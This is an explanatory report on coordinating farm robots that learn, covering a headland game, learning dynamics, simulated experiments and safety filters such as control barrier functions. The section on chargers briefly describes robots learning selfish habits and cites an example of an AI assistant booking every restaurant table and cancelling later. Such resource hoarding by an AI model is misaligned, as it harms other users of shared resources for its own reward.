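Suppose A and B reach the headland gap at the same moment, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets 3 points and the one that waits gets 1, because it can follow. If both wait, they get nothing. If both go, they collide and each loses 10 points.

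| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A −10, B −10 | A 3, B 1 |
| **A waits** | A 1, B 3 | A 0, B 0 |

Each robot does best by choosing the opposite of what the other does. The game therefore has two orderly equilibria, outcomes in which neither robot can gain by changing its choice alone. Either A goes and B waits, or B goes and A waits. But the payoffs give no reason to prefer one order to the other. *GameChat* (2025) also describes this difficulty for robots in symmetric situations.

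There is a third equilibrium, in which both robots go with the same probability p. It requires going and waiting to earn the same on average:

3(1 − p) − 10p = p

This gives p = 3/14, or about 21%. Both robots wait in (11/14)² of meetings, about 62%, and both enter in (3/14)², about 4.6%. One enters while the other waits in only about a third of meetings. Each robot earns 0.21 on average, while even a robot that always goes second in an orderly arrangement earns 1.

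Trying again after a deadlock doesn't solve the problem. If the robots keep choosing with the same probabilities until at least one moves, they need 2.6 rounds on average, and both enter the gap in 12% of meetings.

A designer might increase the penalty for collisions, or score both robots on their combined total so that they have the same objective. For each case, the table gives the equilibrium in which both robots behave the same way.

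| Arrangement | Each robot goes | Both wait | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision costs each robot 10 | 21% | 62% | 4.6% |
| Collision costs each robot 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 0.0009% |
| Both scored on the pair's total, collision costs 10 each | 14% | 73% | 2.0% |
| Both follow the same tie-breaking rule | One goes, one waits | 0% | 0% |

The heavy penalty nearly eliminates collisions but leaves the robots stuck almost every time they meet. Hard limits on each robot's actions have the same weakness, because they can prevent a collision without deciding which robot goes first. Giving the robots a common goal doesn't decide that either.

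A tie-breaking rule, such as "the robot with the lower number goes first", removes both failures. With a fixed order, one robot always earns 3 and the other 1, but if they take turns going first, each earns 2 on average. Altmann and colleagues' repairs in the doorway example also worked by breaking a tie, sending only one robot the long way round.

In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of robots in doorways, corridors and crossings, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) also conclude that robots need a way to break the symmetry. Two people who meet at a doorway usually get through because one slows down just enough to let the other go first.

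### What learners settle on

Two robots that learn by trial and error may not reach the equilibrium with p = 3/14. They may instead learn an order, or settle on probabilities that are not an equilibrium.

Economists have studied a close relative of this game, known as chicken or hawk–dove. If both players give way in chicken, the result is fairly good instead of a deadlock, but each player's best reply is still the opposite of what the other does. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) explain in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that most models predict that, from almost any starting point, one group of players comes to insist and the other to give way.

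They then proved that this can fail when some players judge from a small sample of past meetings. Under certain conditions, the players end up in a mixed state with frequent clashes. A robot that has met another maker's machine only a few times also has a small sample to learn from. But the proof covers very large populations whose members meet at random, so it doesn't directly apply to two robots on one farm.

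*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) studies two learners that each keep a running estimate of what every action earns. Each learner usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it tries the other. The paper shows that with any such exploration the learners settle down, but generally not at an equilibrium of the game.

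For the headland game, their equations give the point at which both robots behave alike as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (3 − 14p)/T

At a temperature of T = 1, small disturbances push the learners away from this point and towards an order in which one robot goes about 95% of the time and the other almost never. Above a temperature of about 3.2, no such order can last. Each robot goes at least 35% of the time, and both enter in at least 12% of meetings. Letting the robots explore more freely could therefore destroy an order they had already learned. The model has only two actions and does not represent a field, so these temperatures would not apply to a real machine.

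### Same goals, different habits

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in groups of AI systems by the systems' goals. Miscoordination occurs among systems with the same goal, and conflict occurs among systems with different goals. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between pricing programs that should compete, and matters less among robots in a single field.

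They also list seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and security. Their work is mainly about AI more advanced than that used in farm robots, but many of the risks also apply to simpler systems.

With the payoffs above, the gap is a case of conflict, because each robot scores higher by going first. If the designer scores both robots on the pair's total, it becomes miscoordination. The remedy depends on which problem it is. A farmer who owns both machines can decide which goes first, while two contractors paid by the hectare have to agree on it.

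Even robots with the same goal can act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues tested this with two language models that chose driving actions, one trained to pull right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in two.

The test was small and used language models that are now old, but the problem is easy to picture in a headland. If robot A always swerves to its right and robot B always swerves to its left, they will swerve to the same side when they meet head-on. Tie-breaking rules can also clash. If A's maker gives priority to the robot with the lower number and B's maker gives it to the robot with the heavier load, A and B may both try to go first.

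Robots can also lack information about each other. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025) considers robots that can see one another's positions and speeds but not their goals. Such robots can deadlock because each has to decide by itself how to pass the others.

### Robots that learn at the same time

Independent learning causes problems when several robots learn at the same time, because each robot's reward depends on the others' policies as well as its own. A robot's results can therefore change even when its own policy and the field stay the same.

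Suppose B goes in 10% of meetings at the gap. A then earns 3 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.7 on average by going and 0.1 by waiting, so it learns to go. If B later goes in 30% of meetings, going earns A an average of 3 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = −0.9. A now has to unlearn a choice that was correct before, and B has to adjust when A changes.

Researchers call this non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that two situations can look identical to a robot but require different actions, because the robot cannot see how another robot's policy has changed. The problem gets worse the less the robots know about each other's policies. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), standard learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to settle on a policy when only one robot learns, but non-stationarity invalidates that guarantee.

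Hammond and colleagues class this under destabilising dynamics, which include learning that cycles. For example, if robots A and B both waited yesterday, each may learn overnight to go. They collide today, and tomorrow both wait again. Kianercy and Galstyan's learners cannot cycle in this way, but they change in very small steps and keep exploring. Large simultaneous updates are riskier.

### Shared rewards

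When a designer scores robots as a team, for example with ten points for every row the fleet finishes, it is hard to determine which of a robot's actions helped. If robot A blocks the headland for a minute while eight other robots finish their rows, the total is high and training may reinforce the blocking. Hammond and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem and list it under miscoordination.

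Altmann and colleagues describe a common remedy. The training program compares the team's reward with what the team would have earned if one robot had acted differently and the others had acted the same. At the gap, a collision gives the pair a reward of −20. If A had waited, the total would have been 4, so the comparison attributes a loss of 24 to A's action.

The method also assigns a loss of 24 to B, because B could have waited instead. Both robots learn that they should have waited, and if both wait next time, they deadlock. The method correctly measures what each robot contributed, but the robots still need a rule for which one goes first.

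### Water and chargers

Robots also get in each other's way when they share a water tank or a charger. The Vermont weeding robots spend about as long charging as working, so two of them can share one charger if they take turns. If each robot is rewarded only for its own weeding, it loses reward when it arrives second and has to wait, possibly for hours. A robot can therefore learn to recharge early, while its battery is still half full.

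If both robots learn this, they make more trips, meet more often in the headland and weed less. Neither robot's battery ever runs flat, so both meet a local specification for battery charge. A booking system would help only if it limited how much each robot could reserve. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and cancels the extra ones later. Without a limit, a robot could do the same with charging times.

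They class such cases as social dilemmas, conflicts in which individual gain works against the common good. They cite a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared fish stocks, pastures and limits on pollution. Even the best model avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs. This is weak evidence about farm robots because they use different software and because overusing a charger doesn't permanently exhaust it.

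### Updates from several makers

A fleet that works well in spring may not work well in summer, because manufacturers keep changing the robots' software. New software in robot B can affect robot A in the same way as a change in the field. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about teammates in general.

Burro releases software every two weeks. If a farm used robots from three makers that each kept this schedule but released on different days, the robots' joint policy would change about 78 times a year. Each maker could test its own update thoroughly without ever testing the combination that runs on the farm.

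*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing AI agents from different organisations together, in the configuration in which they will work. It also warns that some failures appear only after many rounds of interaction. A short test after each update could miss a pair of robots that block each other only when they return from the charger at the same time.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that the most important systems may need rules on the timing, size and frequency of updates. If the three makers released their updates on the same day, the farm would have 26 new combinations a year to test instead of 78. But a problem would then be harder to trace to one update, because all the robots would have changed at once. Using the same software in every machine would avoid clashes between different makers' software, but one fault could stop the whole fleet.

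## What has happened when robots learned together in experiments?

Robots that learned together have coordinated well in simulation when they were few or had plenty of room. In tight spaces they have often jammed, and policies can perform worse on physical robots than in simulation. There appears to be no published experiment in which several robots learned together on a farm, so the evidence comes from simulated farm tasks and from simulated or laboratory robots doing other jobs.

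Almost all of the learning takes place in simulation. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that running it on physical robots would take too long and cost too much. Researchers who have robots usually copy the finished policies onto them.

### A crowded tunnel

Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, simulated a task much like sharing the headland gap. One to eight robots fetched pellets through a narrow tunnel and carried them home. They moved on a grid, and a robot that tried to enter an occupied cell stayed where it was until it picked a free one.

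The reward penalized collisions only lightly. After weighting, a robot earned 0.5 points for each step towards its goal, 10 for picking up a pellet and 20 for delivering it. A robot without a pellet lost 0.4 points for a collision, less than it earned for one step towards its goal. This reward would be dangerous on a farm, where collisions can cause damage that they don't cause on a grid.

The table shows how many pellets each team delivered in one run. The first row is for robots that each learned independently. The second row is for MAPPO, a common method that trains robots jointly. During training, one program evaluates the whole team's situation, and afterwards each robot acts on its own observations. The third row is for the researchers' method.

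| Training | 1 robot | 2 robots | 3 robots | 4 robots | 5 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 35 |
| Joint training (MAPPO) | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 2 |
| Traces and staged training | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 110 |

Eight robots trained with MAPPO delivered a total of two pellets, while one robot alone delivered 43. Four robots that learned independently but shared the pellet rewards equally also often got stuck in the tunnel, because they had a common goal but no way to decide which one should back out.

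Aina and Ha made two changes. The first was a virtual map on which each robot leaves a trace of its position, its activity and whether it carries a pellet. The traces fade with time, and each robot reads the traces other robots have left in the cells around it. The map also holds the density of robots in the tunnel, so a robot can learn to stay out when it is full.

The second change was to train in stages. Two robots learn first, then their policies stay fixed while a third learns to work with them, and any further robots are added the same way. After the first two, only one robot learns at a time, which avoids much of the instability that arises when all the robots learn at once.

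With both changes, the robots formed two lanes of traffic, one in each direction. In larger teams, some robots also learned to stay idle at home. This is the opposite of the failures in the previous section, because an idle robot misses its own target while the team does well. But eight robots delivered no more than four did, so a farmer with the same bottleneck would do better to buy four.

The method would be harder to use outside a simulation. Real robots cannot leave virtual traces without some shared system, for which Aina and Ha suggest synchronised servers, projected codes or radio tags. Servers would make the robots depend again on a wireless link, which the method is meant to avoid. The robots would also have to read the traces accurately.

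### Learning how to respond to a near collision

In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms*, Shtossel and Kaminka (2026) had robots follow written rules for nearly the whole job and learn only which way to turn when another robot came too close.

Researchers simulated 4 to 36 round robots, each 6.5 cm wide, in an arena of 1.5 square metres. The robots searched for pucks and carried them to a base. When another robot came within 4 cm, a robot stopped foraging and chose one of eight directions. After the robots had learned for 12 simulated hours, the researchers counted the pucks collected in 20 minutes. They repeated each test 20 times.

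The researchers compared two rewards. The self-interested one was

r = P − C

where C is the time the robot spends resolving a collision and P is the time it then spends foraging undisturbed. The other reward also charged the robot for the time its collision cost the rest of the team:

r = βP − αC − (n − 1)(α + β)C̄

Here n is the number of robots and C̄ is an estimate of the time each of the others loses. The constant α sets the penalty for each second of collision, and β sets the reward for each second of foraging. A robot cannot measure the time the others lose, so it estimates C̄ from its own experience.

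In the arena with a central base, learning made no visible difference with up to 12 robots, as robots that chose a direction at random collected about as many pucks. With about 28 robots or more, some of the learners did better than random choice. With the base in a corner, one learning method did worse than random choice when there were few robots. In an arena with two bases, the researchers' new method did worse than an old written rule called dynamic window, which sends a robot into the free space closest to its current direction.

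One learner collected far fewer pucks when the researchers switched it to the self-interested reward. It treated all eight of the robot's distance sensors together, which gave it 2⁸ = 256 possible situations to learn about. The new method gives each sensor its own small learner, with two situations each, and combines their preferred directions. It did about as well with either reward, and Shtossel and Kaminka cannot yet explain this.

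Few fields are as crowded as this arena. With 12 robots, each had a square of floor about 5.4 robot-widths across. For farm machines 2 m wide, that would be one machine every 11 m in both directions. Fleets may be that dense in a headland or around a water tank, but rarely among the rows. The experiment therefore gives a farmer little reason to replace a written avoidance rule with a learned one in most of the field.

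The 4 cm trigger would not work in the field either. It is less than the width of one robot, and robots A and B need 3.55 m between them when they meet head-on on dry soil.

### Passing on a warning

An older simulation tested whether robots could learn from each other's trouble. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Collective Conditioned Reflex*, gave each robot a model that predicts where its last command should have taken it. The robot then compares the prediction with where it ended up:

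E = ‖predicted state − actual state‖²

A high score E means something unexpected has pushed or stopped the robot. Each robot sends its score to the others within radio range. During training, a robot earns extra reward for moving away from robots with higher scores than its own. If robot A slipped in mud, for example, its score would rise and robot B would learn to go around A.

The researchers added this mechanism to three learning methods and tested them in three emergencies. The table shows the results in two of the emergencies for DDPG, a method in which each robot learned independently. "Danger" is the share of time steps the robots spent in the turbulence or colliding with the obstacle, and "success" is the share of robots that completed the task.

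| Training | Hidden obstacle: danger | Hidden obstacle: success | Turbulence: danger | Turbulence: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG alone | 40.86% | 36.22% | 48.03% | 97.48% |
| With a penalty for danger | 22.80% | 73.16% | 54.70% | 56.18% |
| With shared warnings | 8.41% | 88.69% | 23.35% | 70.34% |

At the hidden obstacle, the warnings improved both safety and success. Because the obstacle was solid, robots that kept running into it were in danger and also failed to arrive. Steering around it early avoided both problems.

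The robots could fly through turbulence, and almost all of those without warnings did so and reached the target. With warnings, many tried to go around it. The robots with warnings spent about half as much time in danger, but 27 fewer in every 100 reached the target. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the turbulence does, which the simulation does not specify. The designer sets the balance between avoiding danger and reaching the target through the size of the extra reward.

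Farms have both kinds of hazard. A ditch is like the obstacle, because the robots lose nothing by avoiding it. A soft patch that they can cross slowly is more like the turbulence. If every robot drives around it, some rows may stay unweeded.

The simple penalty made both measures worse in turbulence. The robots could not detect the turbulent area until they were inside it, so they had little to connect the penalty with. Shared warnings did not always help. With one of the other learning methods, danger in strong wind rose from 12.15% to 16.25%.

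The mechanism also works only after a robot has hit something. With another of the methods, the first two robots ran into the hidden obstacle, and only the ones behind them avoided it. If the obstacle were a picker lying in tall grass, the picker would be hit before the other robots learned to avoid them.

### Farm tasks in simulation

In *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six scouting routes on the road map of a real 6.7-hectare orchard. The orchard has 107 sections of crop row that a robot can view from the road. All six routes start at the same entrance and are 40 moves long.

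Getting the policies to go to different places was hard. When all six received only a shared score for how widely they spread out, they viewed 0.22 sections on average. The researchers' method, CoverShare, adds a reward based on how much ground the team would lose without one of the policies. With it, the six policies viewed 17.84 sections, compared with 8.28 for a single policy run six times.

With 120 moves per route, the lead narrowed to 28.38 sections against 24.96. Even then, the six routes covered only about a quarter of the orchard's sections. With 40 moves per route, they covered none in two of its five zones.

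The policies trained and ran in separate copies of the map, so collisions and blocked lanes could not occur. In the real orchard, six machines would leave through one entrance and share access lanes, much like the robots in the tunnel. CoverShare divides up a field, but a farm would still need rules for the places where the routes overlap.

Masiero, Vizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Deep Learning Architectures for Information Gain Estimation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to search a field for damaged plants or weeds. The tests used one robot on a simulated grid of 20 by 20 cells, although the full title mentions "Multiagent Field Exploration". The best learned policy was slightly more efficient than a rule that needs no training of its own and always moves to where the robot expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The researchers left safe exploration by several robots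 to future work.

Learned coordination is even harder to find in harvesting. *Multi-objective task allocation for electric harvesting robots* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses an optimisation program, tested on 45 example problems, to assign work to orchard robots that have limited batteries and slow down as their load grows. *Fast Heuristic Scheduling and Trajectory Planning for Robotic Fruit Harvesters* (2025) uses written rules to schedule several arms on one harvester, but cites a 2023 study that did use multi-agent learning for such arms. Arms on one frame are easier to coordinate than separate machines, though, because they share a computer that always has each arm's position.

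For drones, the closest work is *EIA-SEC* by Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2025), in which several farm drones learn to plan their flights together to collect data, take pictures and relay messages. Spraying also involves drift, refilling and people below, which such a study cannot test.

Research on shared water mostly concerns reservoirs. *MARLIN* (2025) reports a 42% better regional water balance than the methods it was compared with, in experiments on data from US watersheds. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Reservoir Management via Murmuration Intelligence* (2025) notes that learned coordination of water has otherwise been limited to small systems. *NDRL* (2025) applies two nested learning programs to irrigation and nitrogen for cotton, which is a different problem from sharing one water supply among several farms or robots.

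### Robots trained apart

A farmer who buys robots from two makers will usually run policies that were not trained together. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, tested this situation with drones that chase two faster targets around obstacles. In each simulated run, one drone with a learned policy worked with two partners whose policies were unfamiliar to it. These came from a pool in which some policies were programmed and others were partly learned.

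Drones trained with MAPPO succeeded in no more than 40% of runs with new partners. They had learned habits that suited their training partners but that the new ones did not share. Li and colleagues then trained drones with a growing range of partners and gave them extra practice with the hardest ones to work with. These drones succeeded in 82% of runs, with a collision rate of 13.67%.

Training with varied partners helped much less when the obstacles were also new. The success rate fell to 44%, and the collision rate rose to 54.67%. The other methods had success rates of 25 to 43% and collision rates of 55 to 70%. On a farm, obstacles change when someone parks a trailer in the headland or closes a flooded row.

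A chase rewards speed, and the researchers acknowledge that the drones sometimes run a higher risk of collision to catch a target sooner. Robots that take turns at a gap have less reason to run that risk and might collide less often. The test is still the closest available match for a fleet of robots from several makers, and it suggests that two good policies can work badly together.

### From simulation to physical robots

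Many studies test robots only in simulation. For example, *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports good results with two simulated drones and leaves real flights to later work.

Some policies trained only in simulation work on physical robots without further training. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four small wheeled robots used such a policy to swap places diagonally, so their paths all crossed in the middle. They completed the task without central control or an added safety layer, but one demonstration gives little evidence of how often the policy would fail.

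In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance is lost when a policy trained in simulation is moved to real vehicles. They used the learning algorithm MAPPO to train four simulated cars at an intersection, then ran the policy in a detailed digital copy of their laboratory and on real model cars 22 cm long. Each test used three cars, with 27 runs of 18 seconds in each setting.

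The policy performed worse as the setting became more realistic, which Beerwerth and colleagues attribute to two causes. First, the simulated cars carried out each command exactly and immediately, while the digital copy and the real cars turned the commands into a path for a separate program to follow. Second, the more realistic settings added conditions such as motor delays, sensor noise and errors in the cars' positions. A policy can therefore lose performance even without mud or dust, because the machine carries out its commands differently.

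In early trials, the researchers used five cars, but the cars crashed and people had to step in so often that the team settled on three. The published results therefore come from a number of cars that the policy could handle.

*JaxRobotarium* (2025) compares several learning methods in simulation and on real laboratory robots. It points out that simulating each robot accurately does not guarantee an accurate simulation of the group, because a small error in one robot's position changes how the next robot responds, which in turn affects the first. Adding random errors to the robots' movements during training narrowed the gap between simulation and reality in a chasing task.

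Li and colleagues also ran their policies on small drones and four-legged robots without retraining. They describe these runs as successful, but the collision rates they report come from simulation. The real robots moved at 0.3 m/s on an indoor course, where 12 cameras tracked the drones and 50 tracked the four-legged robots. A central computer ran the policies and sent each robot its commands.

### What carries over to a farm

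Robots would probably crowd in fields too, because crowding depends more on the shape of the space than on the kind of robot. A headland with one gap, for example, is like a short tunnel. The pellet and collision counts do not apply to fields, since they depend on the grid, the reward and the size of the arena.

**Number of machines.** The experiments cover realistic team sizes, since most farm fleets have two to eight machines. A change in team size is a greater concern, for example when a farmer hires an extra robot at harvest. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) tested policies trained with four simulated robots on teams of 12. The best version completed 67% of a transport task on average, and the other two completed 32% and 45%, but results varied widely between runs.

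Larger teams can do well when they have enough room. In *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026), 128 simulated robots in open space had a success rate of 95.2% and a safety rate of 98.9%. If the safety rate is the share of robots that avoided accidents, one or two of the 128 still had one. The method combines learning with a safety limit, so learning alone does not account for the result.

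With the braking and reaction time of robot A, a machine travelling at 0.3 m/s stops within 0.17 m on dry soil. At 1.5 m/s, it needs 1.725 m, more than ten times as far. A policy that avoids collisions at laboratory speed could therefore react far too late in a field.

The robots on grids stop instantly and never slip, unlike real robots in mud. If A learned on dry soil exactly when to brake for B, it would overshoot by 1.125 m on wet soil. Training on many kinds of ground should help, as random errors did in *JaxRobotarium*, but the designer has to think of each condition first. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many separate gaps, so closing one leaves the rest.

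**Sensing errors.** Laboratory cameras give every robot's position almost without delay. In Li and colleagues' arena for walking robots, data arrived within 10 milliseconds, in which time A from the earlier example would move at most 1.5 cm. The half-second-old reports in that example led to an error of 75 cm. In a field, dust, leaves and lost messages also affect several robots at once, so the robots may make mistakes at the same time.

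No one walked among the robots in the tunnel, the foraging arena, the orchard simulation, the chase or the model-car tests, so the robots could not learn how pickers move. None of the rewards accounted for harm to people or the time they spend waiting. This lack of testing around people is the weakest part of the evidence for farm use. A designer can add simulated pickers, but they will move as the designer expects, and a real picker may step backwards into a robot's path while talking to someone. A fleet that works near people needs a limit on its movements that does not depend on what the robots have learned.

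## How can safety limits be imposed on robots that learn?

Designers can limit learned behaviour in three ways. They can subtract points for dangerous actions, cap the average danger during training, or add a safety filter, which checks each action the learned policy selects and changes any that would break a safety limit. Only the filter can rule out a collision regardless of what the robots have learned, and it can do so only while its assumptions about brakes, positions and other machines hold.

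| Method | What it guarantees | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Nothing about any single action | The robot takes a risk whenever the expected gain outweighs the penalty |
| Limit on expected cost | An average cost within the limit over long training, under certain conditions | Accidents during training, and occasional ones afterwards |
| Safety filter | Robots that start in a safe state stay in one, if the filter's model is correct | Deadlock, and accidents with anything the filter does not take into account |

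### Penalties

Under the reward described earlier, robot A loses 1 point for each second it waits and 1,000 points for touching anything. If A waits 20 seconds for B, it loses 20 points. If it drives on instead, it loses 1,000p points on average, where p is the probability of a collision. A well-trained robot A therefore drives on whenever p is below 2%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points lowers that threshold to 0.2%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Very heavy penalties also leave the robots waiting for each other, as in the headland game.

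A robot trained with penalties for collisions usually has to collide before it can learn to avoid them. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) trained pairs of simulated robots on a small grid. Robots that lost points for collisions learned to avoid them faster than robots rewarded only for reaching their targets. The penalised robots still collided during training, and they reached their targets slightly less often than the others.

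### A limit on expected cost

Constrained learning counts danger separately from reward. The designer might set a cost of 1 for every crossing in which A and B come closer than 1 m, and a limit d on the average. Training then looks for the joint policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected reward and J_C the expected cost. The usual method turns this into a single score,

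J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

in which the multiplier λ is the price of danger. After each round of training, the program adjusts the price, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) sets out:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight rises while the robots exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. The training program usually learns separate estimates of future reward and future cost, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

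Suppose the limit is one close pass in 100 crossings and η is 1,000. If the robots have five close passes in 100 crossings, the penalty rises by 1,000 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 40 points. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of close passes and does not have to guess which penalty will produce it.

The update rule also limits the average cost over training. Cutting λ off at zero can only raise it, so adding up K updates gives

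average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK)

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound on how far the average can exceed the limit. For example, under a bound of this form, if the multiplier λ rises from 0 to 2,000 over 1,000 updates, the average exceeds the limit by at most 0.002. The long-run average therefore meets the limit if λ grows more slowly than the number of updates.

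But this limit applies to an average, so A and B could have 100 close passes in 10,000 crossings and still meet it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same objection, that a robot can break a limit at particular moments while its total cost stays acceptable. Multipliers also tend to swing up and down before they settle, and *TRIDENT* (2026) points out that robots carry out unsafe actions in the meantime. Those actions do no harm in simulation, but they rule out this kind of training among pickers.

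With several robots, the training program must also determine which ones to penalize for a close pass. *SafeDiSTL* divides the penalty among the robots when it trains their policies, but adjusts the multiplier using the total. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each robot its own multiplier. It relies on a mathematical assumption that makes solving the problem with penalties equivalent to solving the original one. *TRIDENT* updates the robots one after another to avoid the non-stationarity described earlier.

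### A barrier between A and B

Most safety filters for moving robots use a control barrier function, written h, which is non-negative when the state is safe. Suppose A and B drive straight at each other and must stay at least 1 m apart. If D is the distance between them in metres, then

h = D − 1

The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When the robots are far apart, h may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all.

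To see why this is enough, multiply h by e^(αt), where t is time. The rate of change of the product is

e^(αt)(ḣ + αh)

The condition makes this zero or more, so the product never falls. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

If the robots start in a safe state, the right-hand side is never negative, so h never drops below zero.

D shrinks at the robots' combined speed, so ḣ = −(v_A + v_B) and the condition becomes

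v_A + v_B ≤ α(D − 1)

With the robots 4 m apart and α = 0.5 per second, their combined closing speed may be at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 m/s.

| Distance between A and B | Highest combined closing speed |
|---|---|
| 7 m | 3.0 m/s (both at top speed) |
| 4 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

The filter then looks for the safe speeds closest to the ones the policies proposed. If the policies propose p_A and p_B, it solves

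minimise (v_A − p_A)² + (v_B − p_B)² subject to v_A + v_B ≤ α(D − 1)

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. If the proposed speeds already meet the condition, the filter leaves them unchanged. Otherwise it reduces each robot's speed by half of the excess, because an equal split gives the smallest sum of squared changes. At 4 m, if both robots propose 1.5 m/s, the excess is 1.5 m/s and each slows to 0.75 m/s. If A proposes 1.2 m/s and B proposes 0.6 m/s, the filter reduces these to 1.05 and 0.45 m/s.

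The proof does not depend on how a policy produces its proposal, so a maker can keep the same filter running during training and after every software update.

### What limited braking adds

This simple form assumes that a robot can change its speed instantly. To follow the limit exactly, each robot has to brake at α times its speed, which is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 m/s² when both start from top speed. A and B can brake at 1 m/s² on dry soil but only 0.5 m/s² on wet soil, so on wet soil they cannot slow down fast enough to stay within the limit.

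With α = 0.5, the robots still have enough room to stop. The limit starts to slow them when they are 7 m apart, and they need 5.70 m to stop on wet soil, which leaves 1.30 m. With α = 1, they may drive at full speed until they are 4 m apart. They then stop 0.55 m apart on dry soil but collide on wet soil. The proof holds for any positive α, but real brakes cannot stop the robots in time at every such value.

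A better barrier includes the stopping distance:

h = D − 1 − τ(v_A + v_B) − (v_A² + v_B²)/(2a)

where τ is the reaction time and a the braking. Now h ≥ 0 means that both robots can still stop with 1 m between them.

*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) uses stopping distances in this way for robots at a crossing. In its simulation, the filter is set for braking at 1.02 m/s², although the robots can brake at 3.4 m/s². At 3 m/s, each robot therefore reserves about 4.4 m for braking, although it could stop in about 1.3 m. Even so, in some states no available braking satisfies the condition. The program then allows a limited violation, and the designer enlarges the safety margin to compensate. For two robots, the program took 1.4 milliseconds on average to solve on a laptop.

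### Sharing one limit

The quadratic program above sets both speeds at once, so it needs a central controller. Without one, the robots can divide the limit into shares θ_A and θ_B that add up to one:

v_A ≤ θ_A α(D − 1) and v_B ≤ θ_B α(D − 1)

Adding the two lines gives the original condition. At 4 m, each robot can move at up to 0.75 m/s if the shares are equal, while shares of two thirds and one third give limits of 1.0 and 0.5 m/s.

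Any such split is safe as long as every robot can keep to its share, as Sah and Keshavan (2026) show in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*. In a crowd, a robot often cannot, because avoiding one neighbour takes it towards another. The researchers simulated 6 to 12 vehicles with different acceleration limits, all starting within a square 5.2 m wide. With equal shares, at least one vehicle had no action that met all its limits in 51% of control steps. Basing the shares on each vehicle's acceleration limit reduced this only to 49%. When a program calculated the best shares at every step, the figure fell to 6.2%, close to the 5.6% of a fully central filter. Safety violations occurred in 118 of 160 runs with equal shares, compared with 24 when the program calculated the shares.

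Few fields are that crowded, but the best shares still left violations in 15% of runs. The program also needs the state of every robot and has to broadcast the shares, so a lost message can cause the same problem that occurs when priorities change. If A misses the message that transfers its share of two thirds to B, both robots use two thirds, and at 4 m they may approach each other at 2.0 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s. To prevent this, each robot can use the smaller of its old and new shares until the other has confirmed the change.

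### When the other machine has no filter

If B has no filter, A's half of the limit is not enough. At 4 m, A slows to 0.75 m/s while B continues at 1.5 m/s. A eventually stops, and B drives into it.

A could take sole responsibility for meeting the limit. It would then have to stop when B is 4 m away and reverse at 0.5 m/s when B is 3 m away, but it cannot reverse if another robot is behind it.

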